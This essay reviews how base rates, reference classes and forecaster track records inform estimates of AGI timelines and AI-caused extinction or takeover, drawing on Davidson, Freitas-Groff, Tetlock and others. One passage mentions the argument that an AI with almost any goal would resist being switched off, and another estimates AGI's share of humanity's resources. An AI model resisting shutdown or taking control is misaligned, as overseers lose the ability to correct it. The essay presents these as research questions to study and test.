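Historians usually date AI research from a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. Seventy years of failure since then give a chance of 10/81, or about 12%, that someone will build AGI in the next ten years. But a forecaster could start counting in 2012, when a neural network won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin and most of the field began to adopt the methods behind today's models. Fourteen years of failure give a chance of 10/25, or 40%. Both forecasts use the same rule and assume that AGI does not exist yet, so they differ only because of the start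 date.

The rule's forecast also depends on the length of a trial. At the start of research, when n is zero, it gives a 99% chance of AGI within ten years if each trial lasts a month, 91% if it lasts a year and 83% if it lasts two years. All three are far too high for an ambitious project that has just begun.

### Davidson's semi-informative priors

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) traces most of the trouble to Laplace's starting assumption that success in the first year is 50% likely. A prior is a probability someone holds before considering the detailed evidence. Davidson's priors are "semi-informative" because they use history to choose a more sensible first-year probability but ignore how AI works. Davidson defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any person, at no greater cost.

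If the first-year probability is 1/N, the simplest version of the method gives

chance of AGI within m years = m/(N + n + m − 1)

Laplace's rule is the case N = 2. The table applies the formula to the ten years from 2026.

| First-year probability | Counting from 1956 | Counting from 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 12% | 40% |
| 1/100 | 5.6% | 8.1% |
| 1/300 | 2.6% | 3.1% |
| 1/1000 | 0.9% | 1.0% |

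The start date hardly matters when the first-year probability is low, because someone who expected to wait centuries learns little from either 14 or 70 years of failure.

Davidson's method can handle a start date as early as 5000 BC, since one could argue that people have been trying to automate their work since then. If every year counted equally, the chance of AGI between 2020 and 2036 would be only 0.2%. But progress was far slower in ancient times, so Davidson weighted each year by population, economic growth or technological progress. This made the period before 1956 worth only about 140 to 220 modern years. With a first-year probability of 1/300, the chance of AGI by 2036 was then about 3%.

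This leaves the choice of N, for which Davidson used four reference classes.

| Reference class | First-year probability | How informative Davidson finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious research field is trying to build | Above 1/3000; perhaps 1/300 or 1/50 | Most |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| High-impact technologies that researchers were pursuing in 2020 | Below 1/100 or 1/300 | Weakly |
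| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

The best data are in the least relevant class, mathematical conjectures. AI Impacts measured how long mathematicians took to settle well-known conjectures, but proving a theorem may have little in common with building AGI. For the most relevant class, Davidson listed 11 achievements with a median time to completion of 75 years. The list includes only successes, which Davidson tried to allow for in the more cautious figure of 1/300. The transformative class has two members at most, and perhaps none that compare with AGI.

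Davidson settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as the central value. The central value gave a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. Counting growth in the number of researchers or in computing power, instead of years, raised the central estimate to 8% and 15% respectively, because both were growing fast. A weighted combination gave 8% by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%, and 20% by 2100.

A reader of *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an explanation of the method, objects that the idea of a "first trial" at building AGI makes no sense. Research does look more like a long series of steps than repeated throws of a die. Davidson tested models in which researchers must complete several steps, and found that after a few decades they agreed with the simple model to within a factor of two. The objection is more damaging to the inputs, because it is hard to judge whether a trial's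 chance of success is 1/100 or 1/1000 if nobody knows what a trial is.

#### What has changed since 2020

Six more years without AGI barely change these estimates. With a first-year probability of 1/300, the chance of AGI in the next year falls from 1/364 to 1/370.

Spending on computing power has a larger effect. Davidson considered a cautious scenario, in which the most expensive training run by 2036 would cost $100 million, and an aggressive one, in which it would cost $100 billion. In one central version of the computing model, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 7% in the cautious scenario and 13% in the aggressive one. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that training GPT-4, released in 2023, cost more than $100 million, which would put spending above the cautious scenario's limit 13 years early.

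The method leaves out what AI can do. Davidson imagines someone who has been isolated since 1956 and learns only how many resources go into AI each year and that nobody has built AGI. This person would not know about the recent rapid growth in time horizons. In 2021 Davidson thought this omission made the near-term estimates too high because the best systems were nowhere near AGI, but it could now make them too low.

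A forecaster can start from an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and then update on the evidence that estimate leaves out. To reach 50%, that evidence would have to be about 11.5 times as likely if AGI is coming by 2036 as if it is not. Whether recent progress is evidence that strong depends on how one thinks AI research works, a judgment that using reference classes was supposed to avoid.

### Reference classes for catastrophe and takeover

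*AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) applies a similar approach to what AGI might do once it exists, estimating the chance that it would cause human extinction and the share of humanity's resources it would control. This control need not be harmful, since people might still direct what the AI does.

The table gives averages for the first fifty years after the arrival of AGI.

| Reference class | Extinction or nearest equivalent | Share of resources or nearest equivalent |
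|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a much more capable species | 6.7% | 6% |
| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids | 0.005% | – |
| Earlier inventions | 3.9% | 14% |
| Serious defects in products | 2.3% | – |
| Governments and companies | – | 20% |
| Existing AI systems | 0.07% | 31% |
| Combined | 3.75% | 16% |

Some of these figures measure different things. The 2.3% is the rate of serious defects in products such as cars, drugs and meat, and such defects are far less severe than extinction. The 14% is the chance that a major invention transforms the world. At least one figure also seems to be wrong. The 31% is given as an average of estimates, but the lowest of those estimates is 34%. Freitas-Groff describes the work as rough and invites readers to change it.

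Estimates from the species class depend heavily on which species are included. About half of the world's species of very large animals died out after people arrived. If people are the only relevant case, the extinction rate is 50%. But there are eight species of great ape, and Freitas-Groff found no extinctions caused by the other seven, so the average across great apes is 6.25%. Across 450 primate species, it is 0.11%. Another possible comparison is with mammals that people brought to islands, where each new predator raised a bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points.

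AGI has no obvious reference class. Freitas-Groff quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice. Greater intelligence may give a species that control only above some threshold, in which case humans are the only example. Freitas-Groff also had to decide how fast AGI would act. Humans took thousands of years to wipe out the large animals. AI might do as much thinking in a few decades, or it might need as long as humans did to change the physical world.

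For earlier inventions, the estimate depends on how many of them once seemed capable of ending humanity. None did, so Freitas-Groff used a relative of Laplace's rule, which gives

chance of extinction = 1/(2 + 2 × number of threatening inventions)

Counting nine inventions that turned out to be false alarms gives a risk of 5%, and counting 81 gives 0.6%. The count depends on how many false alarms the forecaster remembers and on what a reasonable person at the time would have feared.

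#### How the weights change the answer

Freitas-Groff gives the most weight to the species class, then to known extinction threats, and much less to the others. The result also depends on the averaging method. For example, the arithmetic mean of 10% and 0.001% is about 5%, while the geometric mean, which multiplies the odds and takes the square root, is about 0.1%. Freitas-Groff's combined estimate of extinction is 3.75% with the arithmetic mean and 0.03% with the geometric mean.

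The next table applies illustrative weights to Freitas-Groff's averages for four of the classes. Product defects and earlier inventions share the remaining weight equally.

| Weight on species | Weight on known threats | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 5.7% | 0.25% |
| 50% | 30% | 4.0% | 0.06% |
| 25% | 25% | 3.2% | 0.08% |
| 10% | 80% | 1.0% | 0.0015% |

Changing the weights changes the answer by a factor of about six with the arithmetic mean and more than 150 with the geometric mean. Switching between the two means changes the answer more than most changes in the weights do.

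There is a good reason to prefer the arithmetic mean here. A forecaster who thinks one of the classes is right, but doesn't know which, should multiply each rate by the chance that its class is the right one and add the results, as in the mixture formula for a process that may have changed. The geometric mean makes more sense when the estimates are rough measurements of the same thing, but the chance that an asteroid kills everyone is not a rough measurement of the chance that AI does. The arithmetic mean gives a combined figure of a few percent, but nearly all of it comes from the analogy with species.

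Critics call this kind of argument "reference-class tennis", because each side keeps answering the other's reference class with one of its own. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that it is useful to see which ones a person needs to reach a high or low estimate.

### Should such probabilities guide policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not base policy on estimates of extinction risk. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a skeptic only with past cases, a reliable theory or a record of good judgment.

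Narayanan and Kapoor say past cases such as animal extinctions and industrial accidents provide no information about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Forecasters can sometimes use a theory instead of past cases. Nobody has seen an asteroid destroy a civilization, but astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to the frequency of large ones, and physicists can estimate how large an impact would ruin farming worldwide. Narayanan and Kapoor know of no comparable theory of technological progress or government.

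Without an agreed reference class, forecasters have to rely on judgment, and extinction estimates differed by a factor of 100 or more even within the same forecasting tournament. Track records may not help to choose between these estimates. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* describes two hypothetical forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives a forecast below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to tell the two apart by one common scoring method and a trillion by the Brier score. The difference is hard to detect because the Brier penalty for giving a 1% chance to something that almost never happens is only 0.01², or 0.0001.

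This overstates the difficulty, because researchers could look at the rare events separately. If a forecaster gave 300 independent events a 1% chance each and none happened, that would suggest the forecasts were too high, since correct forecasts would produce that result only about 5% of the time. But the events would be things like bank failures and earthquakes, and skill at forecasting those might not carry over to AI.

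Narayanan and Kapoor also make an argument about legitimacy. They argue that governments owe people an explanation for burdensome rules, such as limits on publishing AI models, and that a number without a method behind it does not count as one. They do not object to academic forecasts of extinction, and they think forecasts of AI's economic effects could help governments.

#### Decisions need some estimate

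A government that rejects every estimate still has to act, and its choices imply a view of the risk. Suppose a precaution costs $10 billion and would prevent a tenth of the possible AI disasters, each of which would cost $100 trillion. It is worth the money if the chance of disaster is above

$10 billion / (0.1 × $100 trillion) = 0.1%

A government that rejects the precaution because of its cost is acting as if the chance were below the threshold. Freitas-Groff's two combined estimates, 0.03% and 3.75%, would lead to opposite decisions. If the precaution cost only $1 billion, the threshold would be 0.01% and both estimates would justify it. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves recommend something close to this, choosing policies that help across a wide range of possible risks.

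They also say, however, that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. A reader objects in a comment under the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that a policy would raise it.

Another comment raises a problem for both sides. Preparing for an asteroid strike doesn't change the chance of one, at least until someone tries to deflect the asteroid, but the chance of an AI disaster depends on what companies and governments do, and companies already try to make their products controllable. A government choosing a policy therefore needs to estimate the probability of extinction both with the policy and without it, and a single estimate is of limited use.

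#### Causal arguments where there are no cases

A forecast can be well supported even if the event has never happened before. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists worried that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. They had no past cases, so they calculated how quickly the burning air would lose energy and concluded that the reaction would die out. Their argument was strong because experiments had already tested most of the physics it relied on.

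Arguments about AI are much weaker than that, but researchers can test parts of them. One common argument is that an AI system with almost any goal would resist being switched off, because it could not achieve that goal once off. Researchers can check whether existing models behave this way and whether training prevents it. The results are evidence about AI's risks even though no AI has taken over a country.

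Such an argument is still hard to turn into a number. If a catastrophe requires three steps and each has a 50% chance given the ones before, the total is 12.5%. At 30% per step it is 2.7%, and at 70% it is 34%, so modest disagreements about each step produce a large disagreement about the total. But people can see which step they disagree about and look for evidence on it, which is harder to do with a reference class.

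The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts rapid AI progress, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor's later work in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The reply also rejects treating "speculative" risks as a separate category. That seems right, because the evidence for different risks varies by degree, but it doesn't follow that the more speculative risks deserve precise probabilities.

### "But AI is different"

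People who expect AI to have extreme effects often answer historical objections by saying that AI is unlike anything before it. The 2026 essay *But AI is different* argues that this answer makes their claims untestable. According to the essay, they place superintelligence outside every sample of past cases, assume that enough intelligence can remove any bottleneck, and leave the future system so vague that it can differ from any precedent in whatever way the argument requires. No evidence from history or from present AI can then count against their claims. The essay suggests that this is why well-informed people give such different estimates of the risk.

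The third move is a mistake, and an easy one to make. Someone might predict that AI will spread faster than electricity because it is software. If hospitals then adopt it slowly, that person can always add that a smarter model would have persuaded them. But some differences between AI and earlier technologies are facts, such as AI's ability to write software, and it would be strange to ignore them because they make the precedents less useful.

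A claim that AI is different can be tested if the person making it says in advance where the difference will appear. For example, they might predict that approval times in hospitals and banks will fall. If approvals still took as long after models could do nearly all technical work, that would be strong evidence against the claim that intelligence removes bottlenecks. Someone who says that AI is like other technologies should also name a result that would show otherwise, because a theory that counts every rapid change as normal can't be tested.

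The essay also argues that because historians with full archives still disagree about what ended slavery, predictions about an unprecedented system should be even less reliable. But a trend can be predicted without agreement on its cause. Forecasters predicted the fall in solar prices fairly well by extending the trend, though they disagreed about what caused it. And if the past is this hard to understand, there is also less reason to be confident that AI will follow the pattern of earlier technologies.

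One commenter accepted about half of the argument, saying that the history of technology is a good guide to how fast AI will spread through the economy but a poor guide to whether AI will be able to do all human cognitive work. Electricity, television and the internet could never do all that work, but unlike AI, they had no plausible way to, so the commenter considered their record weak evidence about AI.

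This division is sensible, but the two questions are not fully separate. AI that could do all cognitive work could also help install itself, so an answer to the second question would change the answer to the first. Speed can also be a distraction, because a slow transformation could still differ in kind from earlier ones, as *AI is not normal technology* argues. If people lost control of their governments over fifty years, the slow pace would not make that ordinary technological change.

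The journalist Derek Thompson thinks the most urgent disputes about AI policy come down to whether people see AI as normal. Thompson observes that cars changed the world but did not turn themselves into fighter jets or coronaviruses.

### Assumptions about the shape of technological history

Both sides of this dispute rely on beliefs about history that they seldom defend. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) call the two sides transformationalists, who expect AGI to change society profoundly, and skeptics, who doubt that AI can or will do so. Strong transformationalists think the change is inevitable, while weak ones think it is likely. Weak skeptics make long-range forecasts but expect slower progress, while strong skeptics think such forecasts are not worth making.

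The dispute between Ray Kurzweil and Theodore Modis is a good example. Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, expects AI and human intelligence to merge in the mid-2040s. He accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, but thinks a new, steeper one always takes over, so progress as a whole keeps accelerating. Modis, who studies S-curves, thinks progress as a whole is also an S-curve and that we are near its middle. Much of Kurzweil's data came from Modis, and the two can draw different forecasts from it because the first half of an S-curve looks much like exponential growth.

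Modis's approach has had its own failures. In 2005 he fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at around 72%. About 92% of Americans now use the internet. Modis had called the figure only notional, but the forecast illustrates that assuming a ceiling can be as arbitrary as assuming acceleration.

Fisher and Severini trace such disputes to three questions: whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone can usefully predict, and whether innovation will outpace the obstacles to it. Progress stagnates if the obstacles grow faster than innovation, stays steady if the two keep pace, and accelerates if innovation grows faster. They think none of these questions has a scientific answer, and that transformationalists have more to prove because their forecast needs a favorable answer to all three.

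The S-curve argument is too hard on the transformationalists in one respect, because AGI does not require exponential progress forever. Even if Modis is right that progress follows an S-curve, AI could pass human ability before it levels off. Whether a machine can have genuine intelligence also matters less for forecasting than for philosophy. A machine that did the work of a lawyer would affect lawyers' incomes either way.

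Evidence can also narrow the third question without settling it. Fisher and Severini cite a finding that research productivity halves about every 13 years, which skeptics take as a sign of stagnation. To keep progress steady, research effort would have to double every 13 years, or grow by about 5.5% a year. That is hard if only people can do research, but if AI could do it, the same finding would be compatible with acceleration. Skeptics and those who expect acceleration would then be disagreeing about what AI can do, which experiments can help resolve.

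### What history can still do

A single precedent refutes a claim that something cannot happen. Human brains show that matter can produce general intelligence. The extinction of many large animals shows that a more capable species can destroy others without intending to, and the industrial revolution shows that growth can rise far above anything in living memory. A forecaster who has treated an outcome as impossible should stop after finding a precedent, but can't tell from one case whether its chance is 1% or 50%.

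Reference classes can also expose the assumptions behind a forecast. Suppose someone puts the chance of AGI in the next ten years at 1% and relies only on the long record of failure. In Davidson's formula, this requires a first-year probability of about 1/1000, which means believing in 1956 that AGI would probably take almost a thousand years. Few people would defend that belief. Likewise, someone who puts the chance of extinction at 30% must treat humanity as the only relevant precedent or rely on a causal argument about AI, because neither an average over great apes nor past inventions alone would give that figure.

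History sets wide bounds on AI forecasts, but those bounds affect how much evidence a forecast needs. Karnofsky compares a claim about AI with a founder's claim that a startup will be the next Google. If one startup in a million gets that far, then to reach even odds the founder needs evidence a million times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Karnofsky put the chance of AI that could automate scientific progress by 2060 at about 50%, while Davidson's method gave 13% for AGI. Moving from 13% to 50% takes evidence only about seven times as likely if the forecast is right as if it is wrong, which a few years of rapid progress might supply. Reaching 99% from 13% would take evidence more than 600 times as likely.

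## The record of long-range forecasters

Weighing a base rate against newer evidence takes judgment, and some people may be better at it than others. Psychologists have tested this by scoring thousands of forecasts. Most of those forecasts were about events months or a few years away, while the largest questions about AI may take decades to answer.

### Experts against simple rules

The psychologist Philip Tetlock began this work in the 1980s. He was struck by the deep disagreement among respected analysts about the course of the Cold War (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). He recruited 284 people who made a living commenting or advising on politics and economics, and collected about 28,000 predictions from them over nearly two decades. A typical question was whether a country's economic growth over the next five years would speed up, slow down or stay about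 the same.

Tetlock published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). The experts did only slightly better than random guessing. They had trouble beating simple rules, such as setting each outcome's probability to its past frequency, and statistical models did better still. The experts were also hardly more accurate in their own fields than outside them.

Tetlock divided the experts into hedgehogs, who explain most events with one big idea, and foxes, who combine many smaller ones. Foxes were more accurate. Hedgehogs did worst on longer-range forecasts in their own fields, where they knew enough to fit almost any news into their theory. For forecasters who use history, these results support counting past cases much more than trusting one grand theory of why they happened.

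People often cite Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) as proof that expert forecasts are no better than chance beyond five years. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, found that accuracy fell less over longer horizons than this claim suggests. "Long-term" in the book mostly meant three to five years, and hardly any of the forecasts for ten years or more had come due.

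#### An hour of training

From 2011 to 2015, a US intelligence agency ran forecasting tournaments that came closer to testing the value of base rates. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led one of the teams, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers and randomly assigned some of them to training. The training took less than an hour and taught people, among other things, to look for a class of comparable cases before considering the details. In each of the four years, the trained group's Brier scores were 6% to 11% better than the untrained group's.

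This is a good improvement for an hour of training, but the lesson also covered averaging several estimates and avoiding common biases, so nobody knows how much of the gain came from base rates. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) note that many people doubt whether a unique event can have a probability. The tournaments showed that training can still improve forecasts of such events, at least over short periods, since most of the questions were about events one to six months away. The project called its most accurate forecasters, roughly the top 2%, superforecasters.

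### Forecasts that took 25 years to check

The best evidence on longer horizons comes from forecasts that Tetlock collected in 1988 and 1997 as a side project. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored them after the last 25-year forecasts came due in 2022.

Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. They estimated the chance that each of about twenty countries would test a nuclear weapon and declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible border changes and secessions, such as the breakup of Sudan or a change to the Russia-Ukraine border. Fifteen participants specialized in nuclear weapons, and nine of the 1997 group in borders or secession. Participants spent about a minute on each country.

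The table gives their average Brier scores, where lower is better.

| Question | Share that changed | Base rate | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 12% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
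| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The base-rate column shows the score of a hypothetical forecaster who knew in advance what share of cases would change and gave every case that probability. No real forecaster could have known that share, yet both groups beat that score at 10 and 25 years.

Scores were worse for longer-range forecasts, partly because more changes happen in 25 years than in five, which leaves more room for error. Comparing scores with the base rate helps to correct for this. On borders, the forecasters scored about a third better than the base rate at five years but only about 12% better at 25. The nuclear experts still scored about 50% better than the base rate at 25 years.

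On average, the nuclear experts gave a 72% chance to the countries that went on to declare and test a weapon within 25 years, and 9% to those that did not. The other forecasters gave 52% and 13%. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a follow-up by the same team, found that the experts' lead on nuclear weapons grew as the forecasts reached further ahead. Border experts had no such lead, and gave slightly lower chances than non-experts to the changes that happened. One commentary, *Prediction in international relations is hard sometimes*, suggests that specialists have a larger advantage on technical subjects such as building a bomb.

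Only India and Pakistan, in 1998, and North Korea, after its first test in 2006, became declared nuclear powers in this period. A different decision by one government could have changed the scores considerably, although Tetlock and colleagues calculate that the experts' lead would have been slightly larger if Iran had also built a bomb. They also deliberately chose slow-moving questions to give forecasters a fair chance. Their results refute the claim that nobody can forecast anything in world politics 25 years ahead, but the questions were favorable and the period was fairly calm.

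### Scoring old forecasts of technology

Past forecasts of technology could offer a much larger sample, but few are easy to score. Muehlhauser looked for collections of forecasts made at least ten years ahead and learned little from them. Many are too vague. One forecast from 1964 was that automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, and people could argue indefinitely about whether it had. A 1980 forecast that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000 is much easier to score, because it can be compared with the actual figure of about 6.1 billion.

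Even precise forecasts seldom came with probabilities, which makes it hard to judge their calibration. Muehlhauser also found that most collections had no benchmark for how hard the questions were, and that forecasters often had little reason to aim for accuracy because no one planned to check. Turchin's 2010 letter on political instability also lacked a probability, and it didn't specify a measure of instability.

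One collection of forecasts that has been scored is a list of 100 technical innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, writing in 1967, thought very likely by the end of the century. In 2002 Richard Albright reported a panel's judgment that fewer than half had arrived in time, so Kahn and Wiener were overconfident on any normal reading of "very likely". But about 80% of the innovations in computers and communications had arrived, which Albright attributed to steady exponential improvement in the underlying components. Like the hindcasts of technology costs, Kahn and Wiener's forecasts did best where there was a trend to extend.

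### Forecasting AI benchmarks

More recent forecasts of AI come with probabilities and clear rules for scoring. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) analyzed 69 questions from a set commissioned in 2019, with horizons from six months to more than six years. Forecasters on the website Metaculus underestimated progress on AI benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. About 70% of their forecasts were better than spreading the probability evenly over the possible answers. Their average score was still far below the site's average for numerical questions on all subjects (0.70 against 2.17, where higher is better).

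The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, ran a larger comparison in 2022. Its *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and experts on dangers such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics made forecasts from June to October and tried to persuade one another. They mostly failed to change each other's minds on the questions that looked furthest ahead. By the end, the median superforecaster estimated a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median domain expert estimated 3%.

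Nobody can score those forecasts yet, but 38 of the tournament's 172 questions now have answers. The institute reports the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The table shows the probability each group had given to AI achievements that later happened.

| Achievement | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
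| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, superforecasters more so than domain experts, who had given the actual results about two and a half times as much probability. The same improvements in language models contributed to all four results, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones.

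Superforecasters learned their methods on political questions, where big changes are rare and starting from a base rate usually works. Relying on base rates probably contributed to their low estimates on AI, although the tournament did not test this effect separately. The experts may simply have known more about the latest models.

#### Where caution helped

By contrast, both groups overestimated progress in green technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median domain expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. Superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

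Superforecasters were closer both times because they expected less change. Their caution made them less accurate on a technology that was speeding up and more accurate on two that had stalled. It would be wrong to conclude that superforecasters are generally too cautious, or that experts are generally too excited about their own fields. Over all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

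The typical member of each group did not beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Most of the questions concerned rare events or slow trends, which suit such rules. For a similar reason, no-change forecasts of armed conflict are hard to beat, as the record of ViEWS shows. The median of all the participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not beat trend extrapolation either.

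### What the expert panel expects now

The institute also surveys a panel of AI researchers, economists and other specialists, along with superforecasters and members of the public. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results from April and May 2026. To count as AGI, a system had to beat 90% of professionals at nearly all the non-physical tasks in their jobs, at no more than five times the cost of human work. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

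Superforecasters no longer give later dates than the experts, so anyone who still moves their dates earlier to correct for the errors of 2022 may be repeating a correction the superforecasters have already made. Over the previous nine months, they had also raised their estimates of AI's impact by 2040 more than the experts had. Willingness to revise is one of the habits that made them accurate, but it also makes their 2022 errors a poor guide to the direction of their next errors.

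The panel may still be extrapolating from too slow a trend. It forecast the longest time horizon that METR would measure by the end of 2026 at an 80% success rate, a stricter standard than the usual 50%. That horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by December. This implies a doubling time of about seven months, the same as METR's original estimate from early 2025, although more recent data already pointed to faster growth. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model.

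#### A base rate for famous problems

An earlier survey shows how a base rate can mislead when AI changes the process behind it. In August and September 2025, the panel estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. *Wave 2* (2025) reports median expert estimates of 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Many who gave low estimates noted that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven in 25 years.

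One solution in 25 years corresponds to about an 8% chance of another in any two years, close to the experts' 10%. But OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that two months later Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, announced a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis. AI had contributed to two solutions in little more than a year after the survey.

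An event with a 10% chance happens one time in ten, so this does not prove the forecast unreasonable. Still, the old rate measured how fast people solved these problems without much help from machines, and the question was whether machines had become good enough to change that rate. The forecasters who gave higher figures relied on an inside view, citing AI's gold medals at the Olympiad and its rising scores on harder mathematics. Many of the others replied that school competitions were too different from research. This was a reasonable objection, but they couldn't tell from the base rate how much the difference mattered.

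### AI systems as forecasters

Language models can answer the same question many times with different instructions, so it is easy to test whether starting from a base rate helps. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) gave four models 100 questions about events in late 2024 and compared 37 sets of instructions with a plain request for a probability. In one set, they told the model to begin with the historical frequency of similar events and then adjust for the details of the case.

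This improved the Brier score by 0.011, or about 5%, and a similar instruction to reason from frequencies improved it by 0.014. Both gains were among the largest in the study, but neither was statistically significant after correcting for the number of instructions tested. Asking for several reference classes improved the score by only 0.004. Telling models to use Bayesian reasoning, which means updating a starting probability as evidence comes in, made their forecasts significantly worse.

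The gains resemble those from training people, but the models were much weaker than today's, and a model asked for a base rate may give a wrong one. Later systems search for the information they need. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which several AI agents research a question separately and another agent then investigates their disagreements, often by checking a base rate. The paper lists overreliance on an incorrect base rate among the errors that made single runs unreliable. The system matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, a standard test, but did slightly worse than prediction markets on a harder set of questions.

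AI forecasters have since caught up with very good human ones on ordinary questions. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be chance. A year earlier the professionals had led by about 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still finished ahead of every individual bot. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that bots held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus contest in August. A year before, de Neufville had written that language models could not compete with the best people. Forecasters who extended trend lines came closer, and according to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026), they had long expected AI to overtake the best human forecasters in 2026 or 2027.

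These contests provide little evidence about long-range accuracy, because their questions have to resolve soon enough to be scored. Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) identifies the next problem as measuring how the bots' accuracy falls on less conventional questions. Hindcasts avoid the wait, but if a model was trained on recent text, that text may include the outcomes. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites this problem as a reason to doubt several claims that AI had matched superforecasters. A fair 25-year hindcast would need a model trained only on text from before the forecast date.

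### From months to decades

Forecasts on public platforms are generally well calibrated. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports this finding from an analysis of about a million resolved questions, with horizons from hours to years. The exceptions included some of the most consequential subjects.

In the persuasion tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the short-range questions that had resolved and their estimates of the risks by 2100. The most accurate quarter of participants did not give consistently higher or lower estimates of AI risk than the least accurate quarter. This evidence is limited, because 38 questions can't separate skilled from lucky forecasters very well, and the participants were all fairly good. Still, no one can settle the dispute between 0.38% and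 3% by pointing to the better forecasters.

Skill at short range also doesn't guarantee that someone will extend a probability correctly. If the yearly risk stays the same, a 10% chance over five years becomes

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

over 25 years. Most people in Tetlock's long-range study raised their estimates by less than this. The nuclear experts came closest to the formula, and averaging people's forecasts helped most at the longest horizon. For a slow process that is likely to continue, such as the spread of nuclear weapons, a forecaster with a good record at five years therefore deserves some extra trust at 25. There is much less reason to extend that trust to AGI or a loss of human control, where the process may change and no one has a record on similar events.

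Even a 25-year record can depend on a single event. In 1997 the nuclear experts gave an average 11% chance that nuclear weapons would be used in combat by 2022, and the other forecasters gave 18%. No country used them, so the experts scored better. If one had, the experts would have scored worse, even with the same knowledge and reasoning.

The next large group of questions from the persuasion tournament resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. If he has, the result will favor the experts' forecast by nine to one, but if he hasn't, it will favor the superforecasters' by only 99 to 91, which is hardly any evidence.
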